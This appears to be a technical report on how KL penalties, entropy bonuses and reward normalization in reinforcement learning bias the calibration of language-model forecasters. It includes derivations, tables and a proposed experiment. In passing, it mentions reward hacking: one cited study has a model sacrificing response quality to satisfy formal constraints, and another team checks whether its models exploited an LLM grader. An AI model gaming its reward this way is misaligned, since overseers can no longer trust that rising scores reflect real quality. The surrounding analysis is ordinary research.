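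The proof shows only that learning is slow. With enough training and no penalty, the policy in this example would still reach 70 percent. Wang and colleagues trained their policies for 160 steps.

They also repeated the reinforcement learning after supervised training had broadened the model's range of confidence values. With RLCR, the final ECE was 0.086 instead of 0.145 on mathematics and 0.182 instead of 0.312 on other kinds of questions. The average ECE was also lower with each of the other four methods. The starting model therefore has a large effect on calibration even when the reward stays the same.

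### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's original division by the standard deviation can make a model overconfident whatever its initial forecasts. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, isolated the effect with 10,000 synthetic questions in 20 categories. Each category had a true probability, drawn evenly between 0 and 100 percent, and a minimal policy learned which whole percentage from 1 to 99 to report for each category. With the log score as the reward, ECE was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it.

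With the division, the policy reported 99 percent for every category whose true probability was above 50 percent and 1 percent for every category below. This explains the size of the ECE. True probabilities above 50 percent average about 75 percent, 24 points below the forecast of 99, and the gap is the same size for those below 50 percent.

Bereket and Leskovec explain that once the reports are mostly above 50 percent, the scores vary more when the event fails to happen. Dividing by this larger standard deviation weakens the penalty for overconfidence. A calculation for closely spaced reports shows how far this goes. Let the reports have a small spread s around q. Across this narrow range, the Brier reward rises by 2(1 − q) per unit of report if the event happens and falls by 2q if it does not. The standard deviation of the scores is therefore 2(1 − q)s or 2qs. Dividing by it leaves a slope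 of +1/s or −1/s, and the average slope is

p × (1/s) − (1 − p) × (1/s) = (2p − 1)/s

Without the division, the slope is 2(p − q). The division removes q from the slope, so the forecast no longer stops at p. With a belief of 60 percent, training pushes the forecast to 100 percent, as a reward for correct answers alone would. The log score gives the same result.

The effect also appears in a real language model. Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether lowering a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. The outcomes came from a large experiment that lowered gene activity with CRISPR interference. The ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. All of these runs used a KL coefficient of 0.001, so the penalty cannot explain the difference, and the run without the division was well calibrated despite the penalty.

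### A collapse to 50 percent

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. The models could look up old versions of Wikipedia articles and were rewarded based on how each event had turned out. They consistently settled on the most extreme form of hedging, a forecast of 50 percent for every question, which gave a Brier score of 0.25.

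Levy blames the noise in single outcomes and tested the idea on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One version of the training rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for being close to the correct answer. Another treated the correct answer as a probability and replaced it with a random 0 or 100, so an answer of 60 became 100 in 60 percent of cases. A third rewarded only the right format. Accuracy was about 75 percent with the correct answers, 65 percent with the random outcomes and 67.5 percent with the format reward.

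The model clearly learned much less from random outcomes than from correct answers. The evidence that random outcomes made the model worse is weaker, because the difference from the format-only run was about one standard deviation across runs with random outcomes.

In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets keeping GRPO's division by the standard deviation and writes that this weakens the results of the outcome-based experiments. The division could explain why random outcomes did harm on the math problems, since it would push a correct answer of 60 toward 100. It does not explain forecasts of 50 percent, because it drives forecasts toward 0 or 100.

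Neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus explains the collapse well. Levy gives no coefficient for either. Even a strong KL penalty would hold every forecast at 50 percent only if the reference model already reported 50 percent on every question. An entropy bonus would discourage the model from always writing "50".

Noise is a better explanation, but it is not enough on its own. Training on noisy outcomes has the right optimum on average, and Turtel and colleagues obtained well-calibrated forecasts from it in 2026. If Levy's models could extract little from Wikipedia, their best constant forecast would have been the share of events that happened. If that share was 40 percent, a forecast of 50 percent would have an expected Brier score only 0.01 worse than the best one. A model that already wrote "50" far more often than "40" could therefore have drifted to 50 percent. Once all its answers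 to a question were 50, training would have had no signal to change them.

### How to tell the causes apart

When a trainer changes one setting and repeats the run, the effect on the forecasts depends on the cause. The table gives the expected effect on the average forecast, assuming the reference model stays fixed during training.

| Cause | Direction of the error | Lower β | Lower λ | Longer training | Different starting model, also used as reference |
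|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | toward the reference | shrinks | little change for written forecasts | remains | changes |
| Entropy bonus on a token probability | toward 50% | no change | shrinks | remains | no change |
| Too little training | toward the starting model | little change | little change | shrinks | changes |
| Division by the standard deviation | toward 0 or 100% | little change | little change | grows | little change |

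When a token probability is trained on the Brier score and the model's belief is 99 percent, halving λ from 0.01 to 0.005 raises the forecast from 97.2 to 98.0 percent. For written forecasts, halving λ mainly reduces the scatter between answers. The answers from Wang and colleagues' models, by contrast, varied too little.

A KL penalty and a short run are harder to separate because both leave the forecast near the starting model's. In an idealized form of training, each step multiplies the probability of every report by exp(ηS(q)), where η is the step size and S(q) the expected score. After n steps without a penalty, the policy is proportional to

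ref(q) × exp(nηS(q))

where ref(q) is the starting model's distribution. This is exactly the optimum for a KL penalty with β = 1/(nη). In the running example, stopping when nη = 200 gives an average forecast of 84 percent, the same as a finished run with a β of 0.005. No test on the final model could distinguish the two.

More training would distinguish the two runs. Doubling the number of steps raises the unpenalized run's forecast to 86.7 percent, while the finished run with the penalty stays at 84 percent. Halving β and training to the end again raises the penalized run's forecast to 86.7 percent as well. Real training is slower than in this idealized case for numbers that the starting model rarely writes, so the extra training may need to be many times longer.

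A trainer can estimate the reference weight, w, without waiting for events to resolve. The trainer repeats the run with β set to zero and everything else the same, then collects forecasts from both trained models and the reference model on the same questions. Both runs must continue until their forecasts stop changing. If the penalty acts as calculated, the penalized model's average forecasts are weighted averages of the other two models' forecasts, with weight w on the reference model.

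Another test uses different models as the starting point and the reference. Suppose on a question with a belief of 90 percent, the starting model's forecasts average 60 percent and the reference model's average 50, both with a spread of 10 points. With a β of 0.005, a finished run ends at 82 percent regardless of the starting model. If swapping the starting model changes the forecast, training has not finished.

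## How large the bias is in published training runs

The forecasting projects that publish a KL coefficient use 0.005, and others drop the penalty. With a fixed reference model, a coefficient of 0.005 would move average forecasts by roughly two to six percentage points. That would worsen the Brier score by about 0.003 to 0.006, whereas training improved it by 0.021 in Turtel and colleagues' 2026 experiment. These estimates are calculated because no published experiment appears to vary either the KL or the entropy coefficient and report the forecasts' calibration.

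### Settings in six projects

Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and later added 100,000 questions that a language model had generated. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained OpenForecaster-8B, mostly on open-ended questions, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. It is one of the two forecasters that Dai and colleagues tested. Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR, trains a model's confidence in its own answers.

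Thinking Machines has published two more projects that used its training service, Tinker. *Forecasting with RL* is a ready-made recipe for yes-or-no market questions. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post from March 2026, describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions.

| Run | Reward | β | Reference model | λ | Divides by standard deviation? |
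|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025, GRPO | Negative Brier score | 0.005 at the start | Reset at each outer iteration | 0.001 | Yes |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025, Modified-GRPO and ReMax | Negative Brier score | 0.005 at the start | Reset at each outer iteration | 0.001 | No |
| OpenForecaster | Negative Brier score, plus accuracy on open-ended questions | 0.005 | No reset reported | Not reported | No |
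| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | Five proper scores, one per run | 0 | None | Not reported | No |
| RLCR | Correctness plus negative Brier score | 0 | None | Not reported | No |
| Mantic | Brier score, from 0 to 1 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | No |
| Tinker recipe | 1 minus the Brier score | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not in the library's standard code |

Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 402* gives zero as the library's default KL penalty, so the two Tinker projects probably had none. The same tutorial recommends 0.05 as a starting point for reinforcement learning in general, which is ten times the value published for forecasting.

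The 2025 runs started with a β of 0.005 and followed a schedule that the paper doesn't specify. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes one kind of schedule from early work with human feedback, in which a controller raises β when the divergence from the reference model is above a target and lowers it when the divergence is below. With this controller, the target determines the bias and the starting coefficient matters little. In the running example, where the belief is 90 percent and the reference model's reports average 60 percent with a spread of 10 points, a target of 1 would raise β to about 0.024 and lower the average forecast to 74 percent. According to the lecture, most trainers now use a small fixed β or, in many recipes for reasoning models, no KL term.

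### Why the raw coefficients are not comparable

The best policy depends on the score and the KL coefficient only through the ratio S(q)/β, so multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. The same holds for λ. A trainer who scored forecasts from 0 to 100 and kept β at 0.005 would get the same best policy as one who scored them from 0 to 1 with a β of 0.00005. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the best policy, so the "1 minus" in the Tinker recipe needs no correction.

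Dividing rewards by their standard deviation multiplies the effective β by that standard deviation. With the running example's reference model, a β of 0.005 initially acts like one of 0.0004 or 0.0006, depending on the outcome. In the 2025 experiment, the GRPO and Modified-GRPO runs therefore had very different effective penalties even though they used the same β.

A wider range of rewards does not always weaken the penalty. On open-ended questions, Chandak and colleagues give 1 point for a correct answer and add a version of the Brier score, which makes the range −1 to 2. For an answer with probability p of being correct and a stated confidence of q, the expected reward is

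2p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

Only the bracket depends on q, and it is the ordinary expected Brier score, so the penalty pulls the confidence toward the reference model as strongly as it would without the accuracy term. But the penalty has almost no effect on which answer the model gives. With truthful confidence, the expected reward is p + p², or 0.56 for an answer with a 40 percent chance of being correct and 0.39 for one with a 30 percent chance. At a β of 0.005, this difference multiplies the odds of the better answer by e³⁴. A confidence that is 10 points too high or too low lowers the reward by only 0.01, which favors the truthful number by a factor of e², or about 7.

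The size of the bias also depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score's curvature G″ is 2 everywhere, so a β used with another score acts like a β of 2β/G″ used with the Brier score. The next table applies this conversion to the five scores in the 2026 experiment, as if each run had included a KL penalty with a β of 0.005.

| Score | Equivalent Brier coefficient at 10% | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
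| Log | 0.0009 | 0.0025 | 0.0009 |
| Brier | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Spherical | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.003 | 0.036 | about 1,500 |
| Beta(8,8) | 4 | 0.003 | 4 |

These are local approximations, and the largest values mean only that the score would hardly counteract the penalty there. Beta(2,8) concentrates on low probabilities, so a penalty that barely changed forecasts of unlikely events could completely override forecasts of likely ones. In 2026, Turtel and colleagues omitted the penalty to preserve the scoring rule's incentive, which avoided this problem.

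Implementation details also change the effective β. With four answers per question, as in the 2025 GRPO runs, subtracting the group's average score raises the effective β by a third if the penalty is outside the reward. Answer length can matter far more. In the 2025 paper's formulas, GRPO averages the score's part of the update over the tokens of an answer, while ReMax sums it. If the ReMax code averaged the KL penalty over tokens, its β of 0.005 would act like 0.000005 for a 1,000-token answer. The paper does not describe how the code computes the penalty.

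### How much a reference model's forecasts vary

The estimates depend on how much the reference model's reports on a single question vary and how far their average is from the belief. The 2026 experiment makes it possible to estimate both for GPT-OSS-120B, although Turtel and colleagues do not do so.

For the untrained model, the Brier score was 0.1861 over all individual forecasts and 0.1788 using the median of the five forecasts sampled for each question. If the five forecasts are independent and normally distributed, taking the median removes about 71 percent of their variance. The improvement of 0.0073 then implies a variance of 0.0073/0.71 = 0.010, or a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, which agrees with the running example.

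The same calculation gives a spread of about 7 points for the model trained on the Brier score, whose score improved from 0.1648 to 0.1610. Removing all the scatter would leave Brier scores of about 0.176 before training and 0.160 after. If the trained model's average forecasts equal its beliefs, the difference of 0.016 is the average squared gap between the untrained model's average forecasts and those beliefs. The square root of that difference is 13 points. The running example's gap of 30 points is much larger, so it represents a question where the reference model is unusually far off.

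These figures cover one model and one set of questions. A model's stated probabilities may vary less when it reports confidence in its own answers. Wang and colleagues found that, before training, models mostly report a few high values for this confidence, and the KL penalty pulls more strongly toward the original values when their spread is narrow.

### Estimated bias and scatter

If β is 0.005, as in OpenForecaster, and the reference model is fixed, the textbook KL penalty and the Brier score give the running example, with its spread of 0.1 and gap of 0.3, a reference weight of 0.2, a bias of 0.06 and a variance of 0.002. The expected Brier score is then 0.06² + 0.002 = 0.0056 higher than if the model always reported its belief. For the more typical gap of 0.13, the bias is 0.026 and the expected score rises by 0.0027, with about three quarters of the increase due to variance.

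The table applies the same method to the other settings, using the 13-point gap in the last column and the 30-point gap in the three columns before it.

| Setting | Average report when the belief is 90% | Scatter | Brier cost | Brier cost, typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0, λ = 0 | 90.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| β = 0.005, fixed reference | 84.0% | 4.5 points | 0.0056 | 0.0027 |
| β = 0.005, fixed reference, GRPO's version of the penalty | 88.0% | 6.8 points | 0.0050 | 0.0043 |
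| β = 0.005, λ = 0.001, one round | 84.0% | 4.9 points | 0.0060 | 0.0031 |
| β = 0.005, λ = 0.001, ten rounds with resets | 89.7% | 2.4 points | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| β = 0.05, fixed reference | 68.6% | 8.5 points | 0.053 | 0.016 |

The first row applies to RLCR and the 2026 experiment, and also to the two Tinker projects if they kept the default. This assumes that none of these runs had an entropy bonus. The next two rows apply to OpenForecaster. Its paper describes a "low-variance" KL penalty, which is probably GRPO's version.

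The two rows with an entropy bonus apply to the 2025 runs that did not divide by the standard deviation. The paper doesn't report how many times the reference model was reset, so one and ten rounds are illustrations. With both a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, each completed round multiplies the exponent on the original reference model by β/(β + λ), which is 5/6 here. After ten rounds the exponent is 0.16, so the original model has little influence. The entropy bonus still causes a scatter of about √(λ/2), or 2.2 points, however many rounds follow.

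The last row uses the tutorial's general suggestion of 0.05. This adds 0.016 to the 0.160 that remained after training once scatter was removed, giving a Brier score of about 0.175. All five trained models in the 2026 experiment did better than that, scoring from 0.1648 to 0.1731, while the untrained model scored 0.1861. Applying the general suggestion to a Brier reward could therefore remove much of the benefit of training.

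At a β of 0.005, the KL penalty typically worsens the Brier score by 0.0027, about an eighth of the 0.0213 that the Brier-trained model gained. This effect is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the Brier training with three random seeds, the scores ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682. Checkpoints within a single run can differ even more. In the Tinker recipe's example, the average reward on 256 validation questions fell from 0.826 at step 64 to 0.807 at step 96, then rose to 0.829 by step 128.

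The bias looks larger on the log scale. Mantic's evaluation uses a rescaled log score that gives 0 points for a forecast of 50 percent and 100 points for assigning 100 percent to the outcome that occurred. Training raised its model's score from 38.6 to 45.8. Reporting 84 percent when the correct probability is 90 lowers the expected score by 2.2 points, nearly a third of that improvement, not counting any loss from scatter.

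### Comparing the estimates with measured calibration

The 2025 results do not suggest a large bias. Modified-GRPO, trained on the larger set of questions, had an ECE of 0.054 and a Brier score of 0.192, compared with 0.089 and 0.215 for its starting model. The market's prices had an ECE of 0.043 on the same 1,265 questions. These results fit the estimate for a reference model that is reset often, but they do not isolate the penalty's effect because every run in the comparison started with the same coefficient.

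OpenForecaster is harder to interpret. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, its remaining calibration error would imply a reference weight of about 0.5 if all of that error came from the starting model. The calculation above gives 0.2, but it would give 0.5 if the spread were 5 points instead of 10. The smaller spread is plausible because the starting model, Qwen3-8B, is one of those that Wang and colleagues found repeating a few confidence values. Some of the error could also come from short training, since Chandak and colleagues used only 2,000 yes-or-no questions in batches of 256, which is about 8 batches per pass and 40 over the whole run.

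The gene experiment of Bereket and Leskovec also fits the estimates, since the model was well calibrated despite a β of 0.001. At this β, the log-score formula gives a reference weight of 0.02 for a reference model whose forecasts have an average of 60 percent and a spread of 10 points. A 30-point gap would then produce a bias of less than one point.

Runs without a penalty show how much error comes from other sources. The Brier-trained model of 2026 still had a scatter of about 7 points, although a finished run with no added terms should have almost none. Even a finished run with a β of 0.005 would have a scatter of only 4.5 points. In the idealized model of short training, the variance of the reports and the weight on the starting model shrink together. If the variance fell from 0.010 to 0.005, the average forecast would still be about halfway between the starting model's report and the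 belief.

The ECE also fell by about half, from 0.110 to 0.057, but this may be a coincidence, because for the model trained on Beta(8,8) the variance fell by more than half while the ECE fell only to 0.095. RLCR also had no KL penalty. Its ECE was 0.03 on the question-answering task it trained on but averaged 0.21 on six other datasets, which is far larger than the bias calculated for a β of 0.005.

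### Rare events

The same shift matters more for a rare event. Moving a forecast from 50 to 53 percent raises the stated risk by 6 percent, while moving it from 1 to 4 percent quadruples it. Both shifts raise the expected Brier score by 0.0009.

A KL penalty can also bias forecasts near zero more strongly, because the reference model's reports can vary less there. Suppose its reports on a rare event follow a Beta distribution with a mean of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the trained model's belief matches the true risk of 1 percent. At a β of 0.005, the reference weight is about 0.74 and the average report is 3.9 percent, almost four times the true risk. The expected Brier score rises by only 0.0013 per event, including the effect of random variation in the reports, so a test of the average Brier score could easily miss the error.

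Training on the log score would reduce the average report to 1.8 percent. This is much better, but still almost twice the true risk.

Even a small entropy bonus noticeably biases forecasts near zero. With the 2025 coefficient of 0.001, no KL penalty, and a bonus that treats all whole percentages equally, a model with a belief of 1 percent reports about 2 percent on average.

In the 2026 experiment, the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than GPT-OSS-120B did before training. A KL penalty toward the original model would probably have raised many of their forecasts for unlikely events.

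### What existing experiments vary

Several studies vary the KL coefficient, but they measure performance on tasks other than forecasting. *AGPO* (2026) compares coefficients of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 on mathematics problems. As the coefficient rose, the share of problems solved on the first attempt fell from 77.2 to 76.3 percent on the MATH benchmark and from 11.2 to 10.0 percent on the AIME 2025 competition. The share solved at least once in 256 attempts changed by at most 0.6 percentage points on either test. Even a small penalty can therefore measurably change how often a model gives its best answer, although these differences might also reflect chance variation between runs.

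A stronger KL penalty can cancel nearly all of the effect of training. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) raises β to stop a model from sacrificing response quality to satisfy formal constraints. At β = 0.05, quality returned to the starting model's level, but the constraint score had risen only from 22.22 to 23.00. The task and reward differ too much from forecasting for these results to provide a numerical estimate of the bias in forecasts.

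Studies of calibration tend to vary something other than β or λ. Tan and colleagues compared reward functions and reported accuracy minus average confidence, which shows the direction of the error as well as its size. Bereket and Leskovec compared training algorithms. Neither comparison shows how β or λ affects forecasts.

### A direct test

Researchers could measure the bias on Bereket and Leskovec's synthetic questions, which fall into 20 categories with known probabilities, with only a few changes to the setup. To test a KL penalty, the small policy would need to start from a distribution with a known mean and spread, such as 60 percent and 10 percentage points, and the penalty would use that starting distribution as its reference.

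The experimenter could then train a model at every combination of β (0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.02 and 0.05) and λ (0, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.02). With three seeds per combination, this takes 60 runs for each scoring rule. Separate runs could compare a fixed reference with a reset one, and the textbook penalty with GRPO's version. The experimenter should leave rewards on their original scale and not divide them by the standard deviation.

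The experimenter should draw new outcomes at every step. The original data set has 10,000 questions, or about 500 per category, so the observed frequency in a category with a 50 percent chance would typically be off by 2 points, more than the 1.4-point bias predicted for a β of 0.001 in the running example. Alternatively, the reward could use the known probability in place of the outcome, much as Singh and colleagues used past win rates. This removes the noise from outcomes without changing the best policy.

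The experimenter would record the mean and spread of the reports in each category at the end of each run. Giving several categories the same true probability but different reference means would isolate the penalty's effect. With a true probability of 70 percent and a β of 0.005, reference means of 50, 60 and 80 percent should lead to average reports of 66, 68 and 72 percent. The slope of the average report against the reference mean is the reference weight, 0.2. Raising λ should widen the spread and leave these averages nearly unchanged.

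To rule out short training as the cause, each run should continue until doubling the number of steps changes no average report by more than half a point.

A version with a real language model could use invented categories whose event frequencies the model has to learn from outcomes, then test it on new questions from the same categories. The experimenter would sample about 100 forecasts per question before training, to measure the reference model's mean and spread, and another 100 after training. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of 100 has a standard error of about half a point, which is small enough to detect the 2.6-point shift predicted for a typical question at a β of 0.005.

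A test on real events would be much less sensitive. On the 965 questions of the 2026 experiment, the 95 percent confidence interval for the Brier-trained model's improvement over its starting model ran from 0.012 to 0.031. The interval for a comparison of two trained models would be narrower, because they would probably differ less from question to question. But the expected effect is only 0.003, and results differed by up to 0.005 between seeds alone. A test on real events would therefore need several runs at each coefficient and probably thousands of questions.

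## When a penalty improves forecasts

The earlier calculations assumed unlimited training outcomes and measured bias against the probability that a model would report if it trained on the score alone. Real training data are limited. If only 20 past events resemble a new one, the outcome's frequency among them may be far from its true probability, and a KL penalty that pulls the forecast toward a good reference model can reduce the error. The penalty may also preserve the model's writing and limit the damage from a badly chosen reward, but this argument is weaker for forecasting than for most other tasks.

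### The reference model as a prior

Bayesian updating starts with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis. It multiplies each of these by the likelihood, the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to one, giving the posterior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that KL-penalized training has the same form. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by exp(reward/β), so the reference model acts as the prior and the exponential as the likelihood. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short version of the proof. On this reading, β sets how much the evidence counts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that a strong penalty allows only a modest update.

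For most rewards the likelihood is only an analogy, but for the log score it can be exact. Suppose a model cannot tell 20 questions apart, and 15 of the events happened. Reporting q on all of them earns an average log score of

(15 ln q + 5 ln(1 − q)) / 20

With β = 1/20, dividing by β cancels the 20, and the exponential becomes q¹⁵ × (1 − q)⁵. This is the probability of those 20 outcomes if each event had a chance of q. In general, when the reward is the average log score over N outcomes and β = 1/N, the regularized optimum is the Bayesian posterior.

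Suppose the reference model's reports follow a Beta(5,5) distribution, with a mean of 50 percent and a standard deviation of 15 points. The best policy's reports then follow a Beta(20,10) distribution, with a mean of 66.7 percent. Training on the score alone would give the raw frequency, 75 percent. The penalty therefore lowers the average forecast by 8.3 points, which brings it closer to the truth if the true chance is 65 percent.

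### When accepting bias lowers the error

The raw frequency is right on average but varies by chance with the 20 outcomes. The posterior mean varies less, because the reference model supplies a third of its weight, but it is biased toward 50 percent. The table gives each forecast's expected squared error over all possible sets of 20 outcomes. This error adds the same amount to the expected Brier score on a new question.

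| True chance | Raw frequency | Average of the penalized policy's reports | One report from the penalized policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0125 | 0.0056 | 0.0134 |
| 60% | 0.0120 | 0.0064 | 0.0142 |
| 70% | 0.0105 | 0.0091 | 0.0165 |
| 80% | 0.0080 | 0.0136 | 0.0202 |
| 90% | 0.0045 | 0.0198 | 0.0255 |

The penalty lowers the error of the average report if the true chance lies between about 28 and 72 percent. Outside that range, the bias adds more error than the reduced variance removes. If the true chances of many such groups of questions follow the reference distribution, the average error falls by a third, from 0.0114 to 0.0076.

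The last column matters because a model that writes its forecast gives the user one random draw from the policy, not the policy's average. That draw adds the posterior's variance to the error, so a single report is less accurate than the raw frequency in every row. Its expected error is 0.0152 even when the reference distribution is exactly right. In that case, averaging two reports ties with the raw frequency, and averaging three or more beats it. A Bayesian defense of the penalty therefore applies only to users who average several answers.

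### Does the reference model know enough?

The Bayesian reading assumes that the spread of the reference model's reports represents its uncertainty about the true chance, which ordinary training does not guarantee. A language model's answers vary because it samples its words at random, and it may write the same wrong number every time.

The earlier estimates for GPT-OSS-120B are fairly favorable to a penalty. Its reports on a question had a spread of about 10 points, and its average report was typically about 13 points from the trained model's belief. If those beliefs were close to the true chances, the prior was only somewhat overconfident. The models that Wang and colleagues studied are much less suitable. They reported high confidence in most of their wrong answers and used only a few different numbers, so a penalty would pull forecasts toward those habitual reports as if they were strong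 evidence.

A general formula shows how good the reference has to be. Let v be the variance of the score-only forecast around the true chance, g the distance from the true chance to the reference model's average report, and w the reference weight. The expected squared error of the average report is

(1 − w)²v + w²g²

The penalty reduces the error below v, its value without a penalty, when the weight w is less than 2v/(v + g²). The error is smallest when w is half that limit.

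In the running example, a β of 0.005 with the Brier score gives a w of 0.2. With a typical gap of 13 points, the penalty lowers the error only if v is above 0.0019, meaning that limited data alone put the score-only forecast off by more than about 4.3 points. For events with a chance near 50 percent, this requires fewer than about 130 comparable outcomes. If a user takes a single report, the scatter lowers that limit to about 34 outcomes.

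### Does β match the amount of data?

A prior should matter less as data accumulate, but a fixed β keeps its weight constant. With the Beta(5,5) reference and three quarters of the events happening, the posterior mean is 57.1 percent after 4 outcomes, 66.7 percent after 20, and 74.9 percent after 2,000. A β of 0.05 produces 66.7 percent in all three cases, which gives the data too much weight after 4 outcomes and far too little after 2,000.

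Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers limited guidance on choosing settings such as β. With the log score, the right β is 1/N, where N is the number of outcomes that the model treats as alike, but a trainer rarely knows N. A data set of 10,000 questions might contain thousands about elections and a handful about tariff reversals, and no single β would suit both groups.

The Brier score adds a further mismatch, because its exponential factor is a bell curve with variance β/2, whereas a frequency from N outcomes has variance p(1 − p)/N. The two variances agree when β = 2p(1 − p)/N, so the β that matches a given N depends on the probability. A β of 0.005 gives the evidence the weight of 100 outcomes when the frequency is 50 percent, 36 when it is 90 percent, and only 4 when it is 99 percent. A trainer who chose β to suit uncertain events would therefore discard most of the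 evidence about near-certain ones. Under the log score, the same β gives the evidence the weight of 200 outcomes at every frequency.

Early stopping offers much of the same protection. In the idealized training described earlier, a short run without a penalty ends at the same policy as a finished run with one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* discusses evidence from training on learned human preferences, where an explicit penalty often made little difference compared with stopping at the same divergence from the reference. At that divergence, the policy trained with the penalty scored higher on the learned reward but no higher on the true one. With either method, a trainer can check whether staying close to the reference helps by comparing averaged forecasts on resolved questions held out of training.

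### Protection against a bad reward

The second argument for the penalty is that it keeps a model from deteriorating when the reward is a poor guide. An experiment on agents appears to support this. *Where to Look* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to move through simulated rooms until its view matched a target image, and then to issue a stop action. The share of stops in the wrong place rose from 2.4 percent before this training to 10.9 percent with a β of 0.05 and 23.5 percent with a β of 0.01.

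These percentages count only the episodes in which the agent issued a stop. The share of successful episodes fell from 24.8 to 15.0 and then 9.4 percent, so the three rates correspond to roughly 3, 9 and 14 wrong stops in 500 episodes. In most failures the agent never stopped. The rate measures errors in an action, not in a stated probability, and the comparison includes no run with β = 0.

The reward explains much of the decline. At each step, the training rewarded the model for choosing the same action as an expert program. With a β of 0.01, the model matched 72.1 percent of those actions but completed only 9.4 percent of its episodes, because small mistakes accumulated and it had never learned to recover from them. Li and colleagues also trained a model on rewards for whole episodes, again with a β of 0.01. Its success rate rose from 50.8 to 51.4 percent, and it made no wrong stops. That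 run started from a stronger model and used a lower learning rate, so the reward was not the only difference. Still, the results suggest that a stronger penalty limited the harm from a reward that did not measure the goal.

Rewarding correct answers creates a similar problem for calibration. *CARE-RFT* (2026) argues that unconstrained fine-tuning destroys the calibration of reasoning models, while the standard KL penalty restricts exploration too much. It proposes a modified penalty that has a limited effect when the model raises a probability but strongly resists lowering one.

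With such a reward, an ordinary penalty has to be very strong to preserve calibration. Suppose that a token-probability model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that the true chance and the reference probability are both 70 percent. The best report satisfies

logit q = logit r + (2p − 1)/β

where p is the true chance and r the reference probability. With a β of 0.05, the report is 99.99 percent. A β of 1 holds it to 78 percent, but also blocks learning: if the reference model reports 50 percent and the true chance is 90, the trained model reports only 69. A proper score fixes the cause without any penalty.

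Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, observed this kind of overconfidence in a mathematics model trained with GRPO to give correct answers. The probabilities it assigned to its own words approached 100 percent in wrong solutions as well as right ones. The GRPO objective they describe includes a KL penalty, so including such a penalty does not guarantee calibration.

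### Language quality and collapse

A KL penalty can also preserve abilities that the reward does not measure. *Tool-Adaptive LLM Reranker* (2026) trains a model to score how relevant documents are to a query. Without a KL penalty, the model lost much of its general language ability and factual knowledge, but with one it stayed close to the original model. A forecaster trained only to produce a number could lose the same abilities, which would matter if users also wanted readable explanations.

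*MAGNIFIED* (2026) fine-tunes a model for motion planning, and removing the penalty made its plans both worse and less like the demonstrated behavior. The model was partly meant to keep imitating that behavior, so staying near the reference was itself a goal. A forecaster has no comparable reason to imitate its starting model's probabilities.

Korbak and colleagues give a reason to use the penalty even when the reward is perfect. Maximizing reward alone puts all the probability on the highest-scoring output, so a model that should write varied text ends up repeating itself. This collapse is desirable for the forecast itself, because the best policy always writes the number that matches the model's belief. Variety is useful only in the reasoning, where different lines of argument may uncover different evidence.

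The penalty also does not reliably reverse a collapse. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) studies models that may decline to answer and lose points for wrong answers. If answering loses points on average, training can drive the probability of answering, a, toward zero. The textbook KL penalty pulls on the log-odds of answering with strength β × a(1 − a) × the distance from the reference log-odds. If the reference model answers 98 percent of the time, this pull is about 270 times weaker at a = 0.03 percent than at a = 50 percent.

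GRPO's reversed penalty pulls at nearly full strength on average, but the pull comes from the rare responses that contain an answer. If 0.03 percent of responses contain one, only about one in 400 groups of eight responses would include any. A forecaster that had started writing invalid outputs could get stuck in the same way.

Whether a run collapses can also depend on other parts of the training code. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) compares two ways to filter out unreliable updates. When the filter accepted or rejected whole responses, training stayed stable for 2,160 steps and the model scored 53.1 on a mathematics competition test. When the filter accepted or rejected individual tokens, the model's score reached 51.9 and then collapsed to 26.3 by step 1,237, while its entropy rose from 0.37 to 5.6.

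### Results without the penalty

Several teams have done better without a KL penalty, even when the model could have exploited the reward. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained models to write research plans and had another language model grade the plans against a checklist. Removing the penalty raised the share of checklist items satisfied from 23.3 to 29.7 percent, as judged by a stronger model that did not supply the training reward. The team inspected the plans and did not notice the trained models exploiting the grader.

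In Goel and colleagues' longer training run, the training grader's scores kept rising after about step 120, but the stronger model's scores no longer rose with them, so they used the checkpoint from step 100.

*Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (2026) reports that removing the penalty raised two models' average scores on reasoning tests by 2.4 and 1.9 points. The effect was smaller in *iGRPO* (Hatamizadeh, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model on mathematics with four values of the penalty coefficient, β. The model's average scores were 69.87 with no penalty, 70.23 with a β of 0.0001, 69.31 with 0.001 and 69.91 with 0.01. The scores did not rise or fall steadily with β, and the team chose zero for simplicity.

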